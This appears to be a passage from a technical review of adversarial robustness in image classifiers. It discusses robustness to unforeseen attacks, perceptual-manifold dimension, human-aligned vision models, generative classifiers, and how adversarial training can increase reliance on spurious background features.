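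Izza and Marques-Silva also train a tiny classifier on five numbers, with 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in one class and 0.7 and 1.0 in the other. Its prediction switches class at about 0.6946. The prediction is stable under changes of up to 0.29 at the training point 0.4, but only up to 0.0054 at 0.7. At the switching point, even an arbitrarily small change can flip the prediction.

They then used a verification program to search neural networks for pairs of nearby inputs with different answers. In three networks, including one for handwritten digits and one for traffic signs, it found pairs 0.001 apart in the l∞ norm, in under a minute each. The program ran out of time on two convolutional networks. The search did not require the inputs to look like real pictures.

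The paper concludes from results like these that if a classifier is declared locally robust, it is guaranteed not to be. This is too strong, because most researchers claim robustness only at the inputs they tested, and such claims can be true. Izza and Marques-Silva consider the objection that real inputs follow a distribution that may rarely produce points near a boundary. They reply that one has to infer the distribution from a negligible fraction of the possible inputs, that unlikely inputs can still occur, and that the data may drift. Of these points, drift matters most for spurious features.

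*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) gives a probabilistic guarantee instead. It checks local robustness at a sample of inputs, and the required sample size does not depend on the input dimension or the number of classes. This makes a broad claim about stability practical for large networks. But the classifier in the two-feature task would pass such a check both on its training inputs and on the reversed inputs, where it is always wrong.

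Full global robustness would be a bad goal even if it were possible, because a useful classifier has to change its answer somewhere. Feature alignment is about where the answer changes. The object-only classifier has its boundary at x₁ = 0, and the most robust one has it at x₁ + 4x₂ = 0. Local robustness only requires the boundary to stay out of the two discs, and both the right line and many wrong ones can meet that requirement easily or come close to meeting it.

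Sharpness-aware minimization aims for flatness. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* proves that flatness, measured in a network's second-to-last layer, implies local but not global robustness. In its experiments, adversarial examples often lay in large flat regions where the network was confidently wrong. The classifier in the two-feature task is likewise stable and wrong on the reversed inputs.

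### Changes outside the trained ball

Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks made an early version of the sceptical case in 2019, in one of the *Distill* comments that Engstrom and colleagues answered. They described adversarial examples as a special case of a wider problem, in which models fail under distribution shift because they rely on superficial correlations. They argued that adversarial training replaces some of these correlations with others. It makes models more robust to fine-grained noise but less robust to smooth, large-scale changes. In their example, adversarial training lowered accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%.

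Engstrom and colleagues conceded that norm-bounded perturbations are "a very small subset" of those that matter. They added that they were claiming that models rely on patterns people cannot perceive, and that finding more families of such patterns would support this claim. The two sides therefore disagreed less about the facts than about how much attention researchers should give to small perturbations.

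*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) later measured how far robustness carries over to changes that training did not include. Kang, Sun and colleagues trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them in six other ways. One attack limited the l1 norm of the change, which is the sum of the absolute changes to pixel values. The others warped the image, altered its JPEG compression, or added fog, snow or a striped texture. In each case the attacker optimised the details, such as the intensity of individual snowflakes. Each network received a score for each attack, where 100 means that it did as well as networks trained against that attack.

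| Training (budget in brightness steps out of 255) | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against l∞ attacks | Mean score against six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| l∞, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| l∞, ε = 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| l∞, ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| l∞, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| l2, ε = 2400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Moderate l∞ training tripled the mean score against unforeseen attacks, which fits the optimistic view. Increasing the budget from 4 to 32 then raised the l∞ score by 16 points but lowered the mean score against unforeseen attacks by about 10. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by 13 points over the same range, so some of the drop against unforeseen attacks may reflect a generally weaker classifier. Even so, a higher score against the trained attack no longer indicated broader robustness.

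In a later, much expanded version of the same paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues used all of ImageNet and eight attacks, and ran a study with people to check that the altered pictures kept their meaning. An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 1.6% accuracy against these attacks. A ResNet-50 trained with an l∞ budget of 8/255 averaged 10.0%, although it scored 38.9% against an l∞ attack of 4/255. Its accuracy was 0.7% against an attack that lays coloured polygons over the picture.

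ConvNeXt-V2, a newer and larger network with no adversarial training, scored 0.0% against the l∞ attack but averaged 19.2% against the other eight. A network can therefore have some robustness to unforeseen attacks without being robust in the usual norms. The two networks also differ in size, architecture and training data, so the comparison does not show that adversarial training is useless. Across all the models tested, robustness to the usual attacks was correlated with robustness to unforeseen ones.

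In the largest survey, *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 robust models. They measured the average drop in robust accuracy, in percentage points, when either the attack or the dataset changed.

| Models trained on | Loss under unforeseen attacks | Loss under shifted datasets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞ | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 42 | 20 |
| ImageNet, l∞ | 22 | 27 |

The unforeseen attacks included colour changes and spatial warping, and the shifted datasets included corrupted images and, for ImageNet, objects in unusual settings and from unusual viewpoints. The figure of 42 overstates how badly robustness carries over to new kinds of change, because part of the loss comes from stronger attacks. The l2 models were trained with a budget of 0.5, but one of the tests was an l∞ attack of 8/255, which can amount to an l2 distance of 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image.

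Fog and reduced contrast were among the most damaging shifts for the CIFAR-10 l∞ models, lowering accuracy by 30 and 32 points. This agrees with Gilmer and Hendrycks's example and is what one would expect if adversarial training favours high-contrast features, since fog weakens them.

Models with higher robust accuracy lost more percentage points. The top CIFAR-10 l∞ model fell from 70.7% to an average of 40.1% across the two kinds of change, and the lowest-ranked model in the paper's summary fell from 43.3% to 25.0%. The paper presents this as a sign of diminishing returns. But the two models lost about the same proportion of their robust accuracy, 43% and 42%, and the top model stayed ahead.

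There were exceptions to that order. One model ranked 70th by ordinary robust accuracy, with 53.8%, but third on the average across both kinds of change because it had 46.2% accuracy against unforeseen attacks, compared with 35.8% for the top-ranked model. Robustness within the usual norms correlated poorly with robustness to attacks outside them.

More recent figures mostly concern random corruption, which is easier to withstand than an attack. In *Generalist++* (2025), a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training correctly classified 75.2% of CIFAR-10 images at the highest level of corruption, and 41.4% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. A larger network scored about the same, with 74.8% and 42.1%. *Learning to Verify* (2026) still warns that protection may weaken when the test-time attack differs from the one used in training.

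One remedy is to replace the ball with a set that better matches what people consider the same picture. Kaufmann and colleagues tested a method that limits the attacker by an estimate of perceptual distance, computed from a classifier's internal activations. On a smaller version of their benchmark, it scored 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best training in an ordinary norm. The blog post *Motivating the rules of the game for adversarial example research* gives a reason to expect slow progress. Specifying every change that preserves a picture's content requires knowing which pictures an observer would treat as equivalent for the task, which may be as hard as learning the correct model.

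### Whether local robustness is at least necessary

People often reply to the sceptics that a necessary condition is worth meeting even if it is not sufficient. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues accepted this in a 2018 paper that otherwise criticised the field's focus on small perturbations. In a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *hot dog or not* (2019), they say that errors found by an attacker are "still just errors" and worth removing if possible.

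Gilmer, Ford and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples and mistakes on randomly corrupted images are manifestations of the same phenomenon. If so, reducing one should also reduce the other. The *OODRobustBench* results of Li and colleagues give this some support, because robust accuracy on the original data strongly predicted robust accuracy under many of the shifts. However, the results on fog show that the benefit does not extend to every kind of corruption.

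The reply assumes that local robustness is necessary for relying on proper features, which is true only under certain conditions. One condition is that the budget must be small compared with the proper feature. In the two-feature task, the object-only classifier is perfectly aligned, but its robust accuracy is zero at a budget of 1.5 because the attacker can turn one object into the other. At any budget below 1, the same classifier is robust on every training input.

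The other condition is that the model has no blind spots unrelated to the features it uses on natural inputs. Suppose the inputs have a third coordinate, x₃, which is always zero in natural data, and a classifier predicts the label from the sign of x₁ + 10x₃. On natural data its predictions depend entirely on the object, but a perturbation of about 0.1, nearly all of it in x₃, is enough to flip them. Setting the weight on x₃ to zero would raise the required perturbation to 1 without changing the prediction for any natural input. The score mixes a robust, useful part with a fragile, useless one. Engstrom and colleagues point out that such mixtures cannot explain why the networks in the fixed-order experiment could classify real photographs. The attack would have flipped only the useless part, and the new networks would have linked the useful part to the wrong label.

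## The case that alignment with human perception must be sought directly

The optimistic and sceptical views both concern what local robustness does to a model's features. A third view starts instead from a wider mismatch between the images that a model classifies as, say, a cat and the images that a person would, and treats adversarial examples as one symptom of it. If so, training within small balls around images addresses only the symptom, and a model will become robust only once the two sets match. The LessWrong post *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment* describes human and machine vision as two functions that already largely agree, even on very noisy images. On this picture, adversarial examples are the places where they still disagree.

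### Measuring the set of images a network accepts

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure how large the mismatch is. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to c with high confidence:

$$\mathrm{PM}_c = \{\, x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > p_0 \,\}$$

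D is the number of colour values in an image (3,072 for CIFAR-10), and p₀ is usually 0.9. The set includes inputs that no camera would produce.

Nobody can list such a set, so Salvatore and colleagues sampled it. Each sample starts as random noise, with every colour value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The procedure changes the image in the direction that most increases log p(c | x), clips any value that leaves the allowed range, and repeats until the network's confidence passes 0.9.

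They then measured how many directions the samples vary in. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal directions, the participation ratio is

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Samples that vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others have a participation ratio of 10. If one direction dominates, the ratio is close to 1.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% ordinary accuracy and no robust accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For natural photographs of a single class, it was about 10. A different estimate, based on each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs.

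The gap was wider for larger images. An ordinary ImageNet network had a ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, had a ratio above 135,000 for the caption "a photo of a bedroom" and a similar one for a string of random letters. Samples for both captions looked like noise. Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch exponential because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

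### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set that extends in nearly every direction will pass close to every image, including photographs of other classes. They worked this out for an artificial case in which the perceptual manifold is a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is roughly

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \left(\max\left\{0,\; \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R_{\mathrm{eff}}\right\}\right)^2$$

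where R_eff is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. Two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 have an expected squared difference of 1/6. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d of the directions, so each of those contributes 1/6. In the other d directions, a random image typically lies √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond the ellipsoid's radius counts.

In their simulation the semi-axes ranged from 6 to 30, which makes R_eff about 19. A 20-dimensional ellipsoid is then at a squared distance of about 509, close to the 512 that separates two random images. At full dimension, the simulated figure falls to about 50. (The formula gives only 11 there, because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere.)

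The calculation shows the direction of the effect but does not explain how such small attacks succeed. A squared distance of 50 is an l2 distance of about 7, but an l∞ budget of 8/255 allows an l2 distance of at most 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image. The ellipsoid's size matters as much as its dimension, since a full-dimensional ellipsoid with R_eff = 1 would be at a squared distance of about 468, nearly as far away as a low-dimensional one.

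### Results for 18 networks

If the argument is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, and these should lie further from any given image. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most trained for robustness, and both held. The average squared distance from a noise image to the manifold rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional. A smaller comparison on ImageNet showed the same trends.

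Even the most robust networks had an average participation ratio of about 250, far above the 10 of natural photographs. Four of the networks show what the samples looked like:

| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Participation ratio | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 3,060 | Noise |
| 43.2% | From 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | Unrecognisable |
| 60.0% | 307 (dog), 289 (horse) | Recognisable for these two classes |
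| 71.1% | 140 (horse), 133 (dog), 80 (deer) | Recognisable for these three classes |

Recognisable pictures appeared only in the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks. Salvatore and colleagues call these cases "sparks of alignment". They also compared the main directions of variation in the samples with those in photographs. For the most robust networks, the overlap was only slightly greater than chance. These networks' manifolds had shrunk, but mostly not towards the main directions in which photographs vary.

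### Does lower dimension cause robustness?

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a network cannot become robust unless its perceptual manifolds shrink towards human ones. The correlation across networks fits this conclusion, but it would also fit if becoming robust made the manifolds shrink. Nobody had trained any of the networks to lower the dimension of its manifolds, and many had been trained for local robustness, so the lower dimension may be a by-product. A better test would be to train a network only to have low-dimensional manifolds and then measure its robust accuracy. The network with 43.2% robust accuracy also weakens the claim, because its frog manifold had nearly the same participation ratio as that of a network with no robustness.

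The sampling method itself creates part of the correlation, so the two predictions are not independent. When a network is very fragile, a noise image needs only a tiny change to reach 90% confidence, so the samples are still almost pure noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, which is almost the same as the figure reported for the standard network. With a robust network, the procedure has to move further from its starting point, which increases the measured distance and leaves less of the original noise in the samples.

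To check that noise was a fair starting point, Salvatore and colleagues also started from photographs of other classes and measured the distance to the "truck" manifold. The distances were slightly shorter but closely tracked those from noise. This supports the claim about distance, but they did not report the participation ratio of the new samples. For a fragile network, those samples would look almost identical to the photographs they started from, so their participation ratio would probably be close to that of photographs. The same manifold could then appear to have about 10 dimensions or about 3,060, depending on where sampling begins.

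The confidence threshold is also a problem because robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% confidence to test photographs they classify correctly. At p₀ = 0.9, a robust network's "cat" manifold therefore probably leaves out most real photographs of cats. Reaching the threshold also takes a larger change when a network is generally less confident, so some of the apparent effect of robustness may come from low confidence. For CLIP, the threshold was an image-caption similarity of 0.6, while natural images usually reach about 0.3 with short captions.

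The comparison is also incomplete on the human side, because natural photographs of cats are only some of the images that a person would accept as a cat. People also recognise cats in sketches, silhouettes and grainy pictures, and a picture of a cat still shows a cat if any one pixel changes slightly. The set of images that people accept as cats therefore extends in all 3,072 directions too, in the strict geometric sense.

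This problem affects the participation ratio less than one might expect. Suppose colour values in the photographs have a standard deviation of 0.25, roughly as in CIFAR-10. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every value raises the ratio only from 10 to about 13, and noise of 0.25 raises it only to about 40. A wider human set is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between 10 and 3,060, though it could explain more of the gap between 10 and the ratios of 80 to 140 for the best classes.

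Finally, the dimension of the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class does not show which features the network uses. In the two-feature task from the previous section, the inputs that a linear classifier accepts lie on one side of a line, so their dimension is the same whether the line separates objects or backgrounds. A network that recognised deer by woodland could have a low-dimensional "deer" manifold made up of realistic images of woodland. Lower dimension may be part of matching human perception, but when Reznik and colleagues compared 17 robust classifiers with human judgements, the more robust ones did not agree more with people.

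### Do more human-like models resist attacks better?

If robustness follows from alignment with human perception, models that score higher on tests of human-likeness should be harder to attack. Hoak, Li and McDaniel tested this in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* with 144 ImageNet models and 105 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a library for comparing vision models with biological vision. Neural benchmarks compare a model's activations with recordings from the visual cortex, behavioural benchmarks compare its responses with people's, and engineering benchmarks measure its accuracy on tasks such as recognising distorted images. The researchers attacked every model with AutoAttack at three perturbation budgets and calculated how much of the variation in robust accuracy each benchmark type's average score explained.

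| Average score | ε = 0.25/255 | ε = 0.5/255 | ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

None of the three relationships was statistically significant at the largest attack budget. The average behavioural score, which is closest to what most people mean by human-like vision, had almost no predictive value for attacks larger than the smallest.

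Some individual benchmarks predicted robust accuracy better. At a budget of 1/255, the best neural predictor was how closely a model matched responses to natural textures in V2, an early area of the visual cortex. The best engineering predictors measured how often a model answered according to shape when a picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. At the two larger budgets, many behavioural benchmarks and several neural benchmarks based on brain scans were negatively correlated with robust accuracy.

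Hoak and colleagues describe the best individual benchmarks as strong predictors, but their plot's correlation scale runs only from about −0.4 to 0.4, and a correlation of 0.4 explains 16% of the variation. With 105 benchmarks and three budgets, a few fairly large correlations would also appear by chance. The sample included some adversarially trained models, and the most robust models formed a tight group with similar benchmark scores. If that group consists mainly of adversarially trained models, the correlation with shape may reflect the effects of adversarial training rather than those of a preference for shape.

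The small budgets also limit what the study can show about features. Even the largest, 1/255, is only a quarter of the commonly used 4/255. Crawford and colleagues found that most successful attacks at 1/255 on a standard CIFAR-10 network exploited bugs specific to that network. If ImageNet models are similar, a model's robust accuracy at these budgets may depend mostly on how many bugs it has, which may be unrelated to how human-like its features are.

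Hoak and colleagues had to leave seven networks with a first stage modelled on the primary visual cortex out of their results because AutoAttack did not run on them. These networks had seemed more robust in earlier work, but Hoak and colleagues suggest that the earlier attacks may have overestimated their robustness.

### Training on human judgements

Comparing existing models cannot show what happens when someone deliberately makes a model more human-like. In *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, Feng, Linsley and colleagues compared two ways of doing this, adversarial training and harmonization. Harmonization trains a network to rely on the parts of an image that people find useful for recognising the object. For each network, they found the smallest perturbation that changed its answer, then measured the perturbation's size and how much it targeted the pixels that matter to human observers.

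Among ordinary networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tolerated larger adversarial perturbations, but those perturbations were less concentrated on the pixels that matter to people. Both training methods increased tolerance and shifted the perturbations toward those pixels, but only the harmonized networks kept their ImageNet accuracy.

This is the best evidence for the third view, because harmonization makes attacks harder without training on them. But adversarial training also brought the perturbations closer to human-relevant pixels, as the optimistic view predicts, so alignment and robustness may each improve the other.

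Harmonization appears to change the features a network uses as well as its score, since successful attacks have to alter different parts of the image. However, the measurement is close to what harmonization trains for, and a network can rely on the same parts of an image as people do without using the same features. For example, it could respond to a faint texture on a bird's wing that people ignore when they look at the wing.

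Another approach trains a network's representation to match people's judgements of which images are alike, as in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024). In principle, these judgements contain information that class labels lack. Suppose people see a duck on a lake, a duck in a wood and a woodpecker in a wood, and pair the two ducks. A network trained to reproduce this choice has to give the bird more weight than the background. Training on labels alone doesn't require this if every duck in the training set is on water.

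How far training on human similarity judgements changes a network's features depends on which images people compare. If every duck they see is on a lake, the network can reproduce their judgements by comparing lakes. People who aren't told what to compare may also pair pictures by scene or colour. A closer match to human judgements is therefore a higher score on a test of human-likeness, but finding out what a classifier built on the representation uses still requires changing the background separately. Judgements about natural photographs also don't directly constrain the noise images that fill the perceptual manifolds of fragile networks.

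### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given an image, p(y | x). A generative classifier learns how probable an image is given each label, p(x | y), and then uses Bayes' rule to choose the label:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \; p(x \mid y)\, p(y)$$

In *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023), Jaini, Clark and Geirhos turned image generators into classifiers in this way. Imagen and Stable Diffusion generate images by removing noise, so they added noise to a test picture and had the model reconstruct it from the prompt "A bad photo of a dog", then did the same for every other class. The classifier's answer was the class whose prompt gave the closest reconstruction.

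Imagen and Stable Diffusion classified pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a dog with the texture of clocks. When the answer matched either the shape or the texture, Imagen chose the shape 99% of the time and Stable Diffusion 93%, compared with an average of 96% for people and only 21% for a standard ResNet-50. On 17 sets of distorted or unusual images, Imagen's mistakes also matched people's mistakes better than any other tested model's did, although people still agreed with one another much more.

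One control experiment makes the shape result less impressive. Jaini and colleagues suspected that the added noise pushes a model towards shape by hiding fine texture. To check, they trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on noisy images and tested it with and without the same noise.

| ResNet-50 | Shape choices | Accuracy on 17 unusual datasets | Agreement with human errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
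| Noise in training only | 57% | 57% | 0.24 |
| Noise in training and testing | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

When noise was added in both training and testing, the network chose shape far more often, but it became less accurate and its errors became less like people's. The noise changes which information reaches the network and therefore which features it uses, but a higher shape score does not mean that the network sees more like a person. Jaini and colleagues also note that their models differ in size, training data and language components, so they cannot attribute Imagen's results to generative classification alone.

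*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) made a fairer comparison by training both kinds of classifier from scratch on the same data. One dataset was Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group of test images or, for Camelyon, on tissue slides from a hospital not in the training data.

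| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | Best of three methods against shortcuts | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |

The Waterbirds result is evidence that the features really changed, because the worst-performing groups are the ones where the background points to the wrong answer. The advantage on CelebA is small, since balancing the classes does nearly as well.

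Li, Kumar and Pathak attribute the difference to the training objectives. Once an ordinary classifier gets most training pictures right by using the background, its loss on them is nearly zero, so further training teaches it little about the bird. A generative classifier is trained to model the whole picture, so it keeps learning about both the bird and the background. Larger ordinary classifiers did no better on Waterbirds.

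A model that learns both features can still rely on one much more than the other. Li, Kumar and Pathak studied this with an artificial task and a simple generative classifier whose weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, as in the best ordinary classifier for two Gaussian clouds. The proper feature has a mean equal to the label and a standard deviation of 0.15. The spurious feature matches the label 90% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. If its size is 1, it has a mean of 0.8 in the direction of the label and a variance of 0.36. With unlimited data, the proper feature gets a weight of 1/0.15² ≈ 44 and the spurious one 0.8/0.36 ≈ 2.2, so the classifier nearly ignores the spurious feature.

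A generative classifier gives more weight to features that predict the label consistently, which may not be the proper ones. If the proper feature's standard deviation rises to 0.6, its weight drops to 2.8, close to that of the spurious feature. In the simulations of Li, Kumar and Pathak, the generative classifier then did worse than the ordinary one, both on data like the training data and on the minority group. In the two-feature task of the previous section, where the background matches the label in every training image, nothing would lead a generative classifier to weight the object more heavily than the background.

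Consistency is also different from local robustness. Suppose the proper feature and its random variation both became a hundred times fainter. This generative classifier would multiply the feature's weight by a hundred and give the same answers, but an attacker could now flip the feature with a change a hundred times smaller. A classifier can therefore rely on proper features without being robust, so the third view holds only if alignment also includes people's insensitivity to faint patterns.

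### Perceptual distances in place of pixel norms

One can also keep adversarial training and change the definition of a small change. A perceptual distance compares two images by the activations that they produce in a chosen network:

$$d(x, x') = \|\varphi(x) - \varphi(x')\|_2$$

where φ(x) is a list of activations, usually rescaled. The attacker may then make any change that keeps d below the budget, including some that alter many pixels. The modest gain against unforeseen attacks that Kaufmann and colleagues found with this kind of training does not reveal whether the network relied on different features.

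In the two-feature task, a better distance can force the classifier to use the proper feature. Suppose the distance counts a change to the background at a tenth of its size, and the attacker's limit is 0.9. Reversing the background from 4 to −4 is a distance of 0.8, so the attacker can do it. Moving the object from 1 to 0, where its class becomes ambiguous, is a distance of 1, so the attacker cannot. Any classifier that withstands every allowed change must therefore answer correctly when the background reverses. This works only because whoever chose the distance already knew which feature was the background.

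A distance taken from a trained classifier may wrongly treat a change of background as larger than a change of object. In that task, the classifier with the largest robust margin has a single output, (x₁ + 4x₂)/√17. Reversing the background changes this output by 7.8, while turning the object into one of the other class changes it by only 0.5. Since 0.5 is within the same budget of 0.9, adversarial training with this distance would penalise a classifier for changing its prediction when the object changes class.

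## Can a robust model rely on spurious features?

In the two-feature example, a robust classifier relied on the background because the background predicted the label perfectly and had the stronger signal. Robustness training could also create such reliance in a model that would otherwise have little of it. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope et al., 2022) provided an early sign of this by adding noise to either the object or the background in about 26,000 pictures from ten classes. Adversarial training made ResNets more sensitive to the background, relative to the object, than ordinary training did.

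The result was surprising because many researchers had blamed adversarial examples on spurious features. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) offered a mathematical explanation and tested it on a larger set of networks.

### The cost of an attack in a linear model

Their model predicts a number rather than a class. The input X is a list of features that follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The correct answer is

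$$Y = \langle X, \theta^{\mathrm{opt}} \rangle + W$$

where ⟨X, θ⟩ is the sum of the features weighted by θ, and W is independent Gaussian noise with variance σ_w². The weights θ^opt are zero for every spurious feature. Spurious features may correlate with the proper ones, but they reveal nothing more about Y once the proper features are known.

Ordinary training minimises the average squared error. With unlimited data it finds θ^opt, so it ignores the spurious features. Adversarial training instead minimises

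$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \big(Y - \langle X+\delta, \theta\rangle\big)^2\right]$$

where p specifies the attacker's norm and ε is the budget.

Write r = Y − ⟨X, θ⟩ for the error before the attack. The perturbation δ changes the prediction by ⟨δ, θ⟩. By Hölder's inequality, this change is at most ε‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The attacker can always reach that limit and can choose the direction that makes the error larger, so the worst squared error is (|r| + ε‖θ‖_q)². Its average is

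$$\mathbb{E}[r^2] + 2\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\,\mathbb{E}|r| + \varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2$$

The error r is Gaussian with mean zero and variance

$$\sigma^2 = (\theta-\theta^{\mathrm{opt}})^{T}\,\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^{\mathrm{opt}}) + \sigma_w^2$$

so E[r²] = σ² and E|r| = c₁σ, where c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. Substituting these values and completing the square gives

$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma^2 + \big(c_1\,\sigma + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

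where c₂ = 1 − c₁² ≈ 0.36.

The loss depends on the weights only through σ, the typical error without an attack, and ‖θ‖_q, which determines how far the attacker can push the prediction. σ is smallest at θ^opt, but adversarial training increases it somewhat to reduce ‖θ‖_q. A spurious feature can help with this tradeoff if it correlates with the proper ones.

### Why the attacker's norm matters

Suppose there is one proper and one spurious feature, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The correct answer is the proper feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the attacker's budget is 0.5. The formula gives these losses for three choices of weights:

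| Weights (proper, spurious) | No attack | l1 attack | l2 attack | l∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.010 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| (0.93, 0), the best without the spurious feature | 0.015 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.026 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Giving weight to the spurious feature makes predictions on unattacked inputs worse but lowers the loss under l1 and l2 attacks. Against an l1 attacker, ‖θ‖_q is the largest weight, and against an l2 attacker it is the ordinary length of θ. Both get smaller when a model spreads its weight over more features, because the attacker must divide the budget among them. Moayeri and colleagues describe this as a game in which, if the model uses only proper features, the attacker uses the whole budget on those and leaves the spurious features clean, so the model benefits from using them.

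An l∞ attacker can change every feature by the full budget at once, so spreading the weight across features doesn't help. For this attacker, ‖θ‖_q is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for (0.8, 0.2) and 0.93 for the best model without the spurious feature.

A spurious feature can still help against an l∞ attacker if its values are large, because it then needs only a small weight. If its values were ten times as large, a weight of 0.02 would have the same effect as 0.2 did. The weights would add up to 0.82 and the loss would fall to 0.30. With two features, the formula implies that l∞ training uses the spurious one only if the ratio of its scale to the proper feature's, multiplied by their correlation, is more than 1. At a correlation of 0.8, the spurious feature's scale must be more than 1.25 times the proper feature's.

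Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern numerically with two proper and three spurious features. The spurious features' share of the squared weights grew with the l1 or l2 budget. Under l∞ training, the share grew only when they scaled up the spurious features. When they changed the correlations in the test data, performance dropped more for models trained on all the features than for models restricted to the proper ones.

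The sum of absolute weights is also the penalty in the lasso, a statistical method that often sets many weights to zero. This may be related to the finding in *Inequality phenomenon in l∞-adversarial training, and its unrealized threats* (Duan, Chen and colleagues) that a few features dominate the predictions of l∞-trained models. If so, the effect on feature alignment depends on whether those few features belong to the object.

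Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge limits to the theorem. It treats proper and spurious features as separate parts of the input, which suits backgrounds better than colour, since a spurious colour cast also covers the object. It also describes the goal of adversarial training with unlimited data, rather than what a network learns from a finite training set.

### Tests on twenty robust networks

Moayeri and colleagues tested the prediction on photographs using 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks from the earlier study of transfer learning. Ten were ResNet-18s and ten were ResNet-50s. Each group covered five l2 budgets, from 0.25 to 5, and five l∞ budgets, from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

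One test used ImageNet-9, a dataset with nine broad classes. *Noise or Signal* (2020) introduced the dataset and included two versions with objects cut out and pasted onto new backgrounds. The new background comes from another image of the same class in one version and from an image of a random class in the other. Both versions contain pasted objects, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of a misleading background rather than of the pasting.

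When the background no longer matched the class, the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, while the ResNet-50 with an l2 budget of 5 lost 18.9%.

The other test used Waterbirds, where 95% of the training pictures show a bird on its usual background. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new final layer to separate waterbirds from landbirds. They then compared accuracy for birds on usual and unusual backgrounds. The table shows how many robust networks had a larger accuracy gap than ordinary ones.

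| Test | l2-trained networks | l∞-trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The gaps mostly grew with the training budget. This is good evidence that l2 training increases reliance on backgrounds, but the results for l∞ training are close to an even split.

Tests with noise showed a similar difference between the norms. Larger l2 budgets made networks less sensitive to the object relative to the background on both the ten-class dataset and the thousand-class Salient ImageNet. Larger l∞ budgets had this effect only on the ten-class dataset. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that backgrounds differ less between a thousand fine-grained classes than between ten very different ones, so a smaller change can make one class's background look like another's. In the terms of their theorem, the spurious features are smaller in scale, so l∞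 training is less likely to make a model rely on them.

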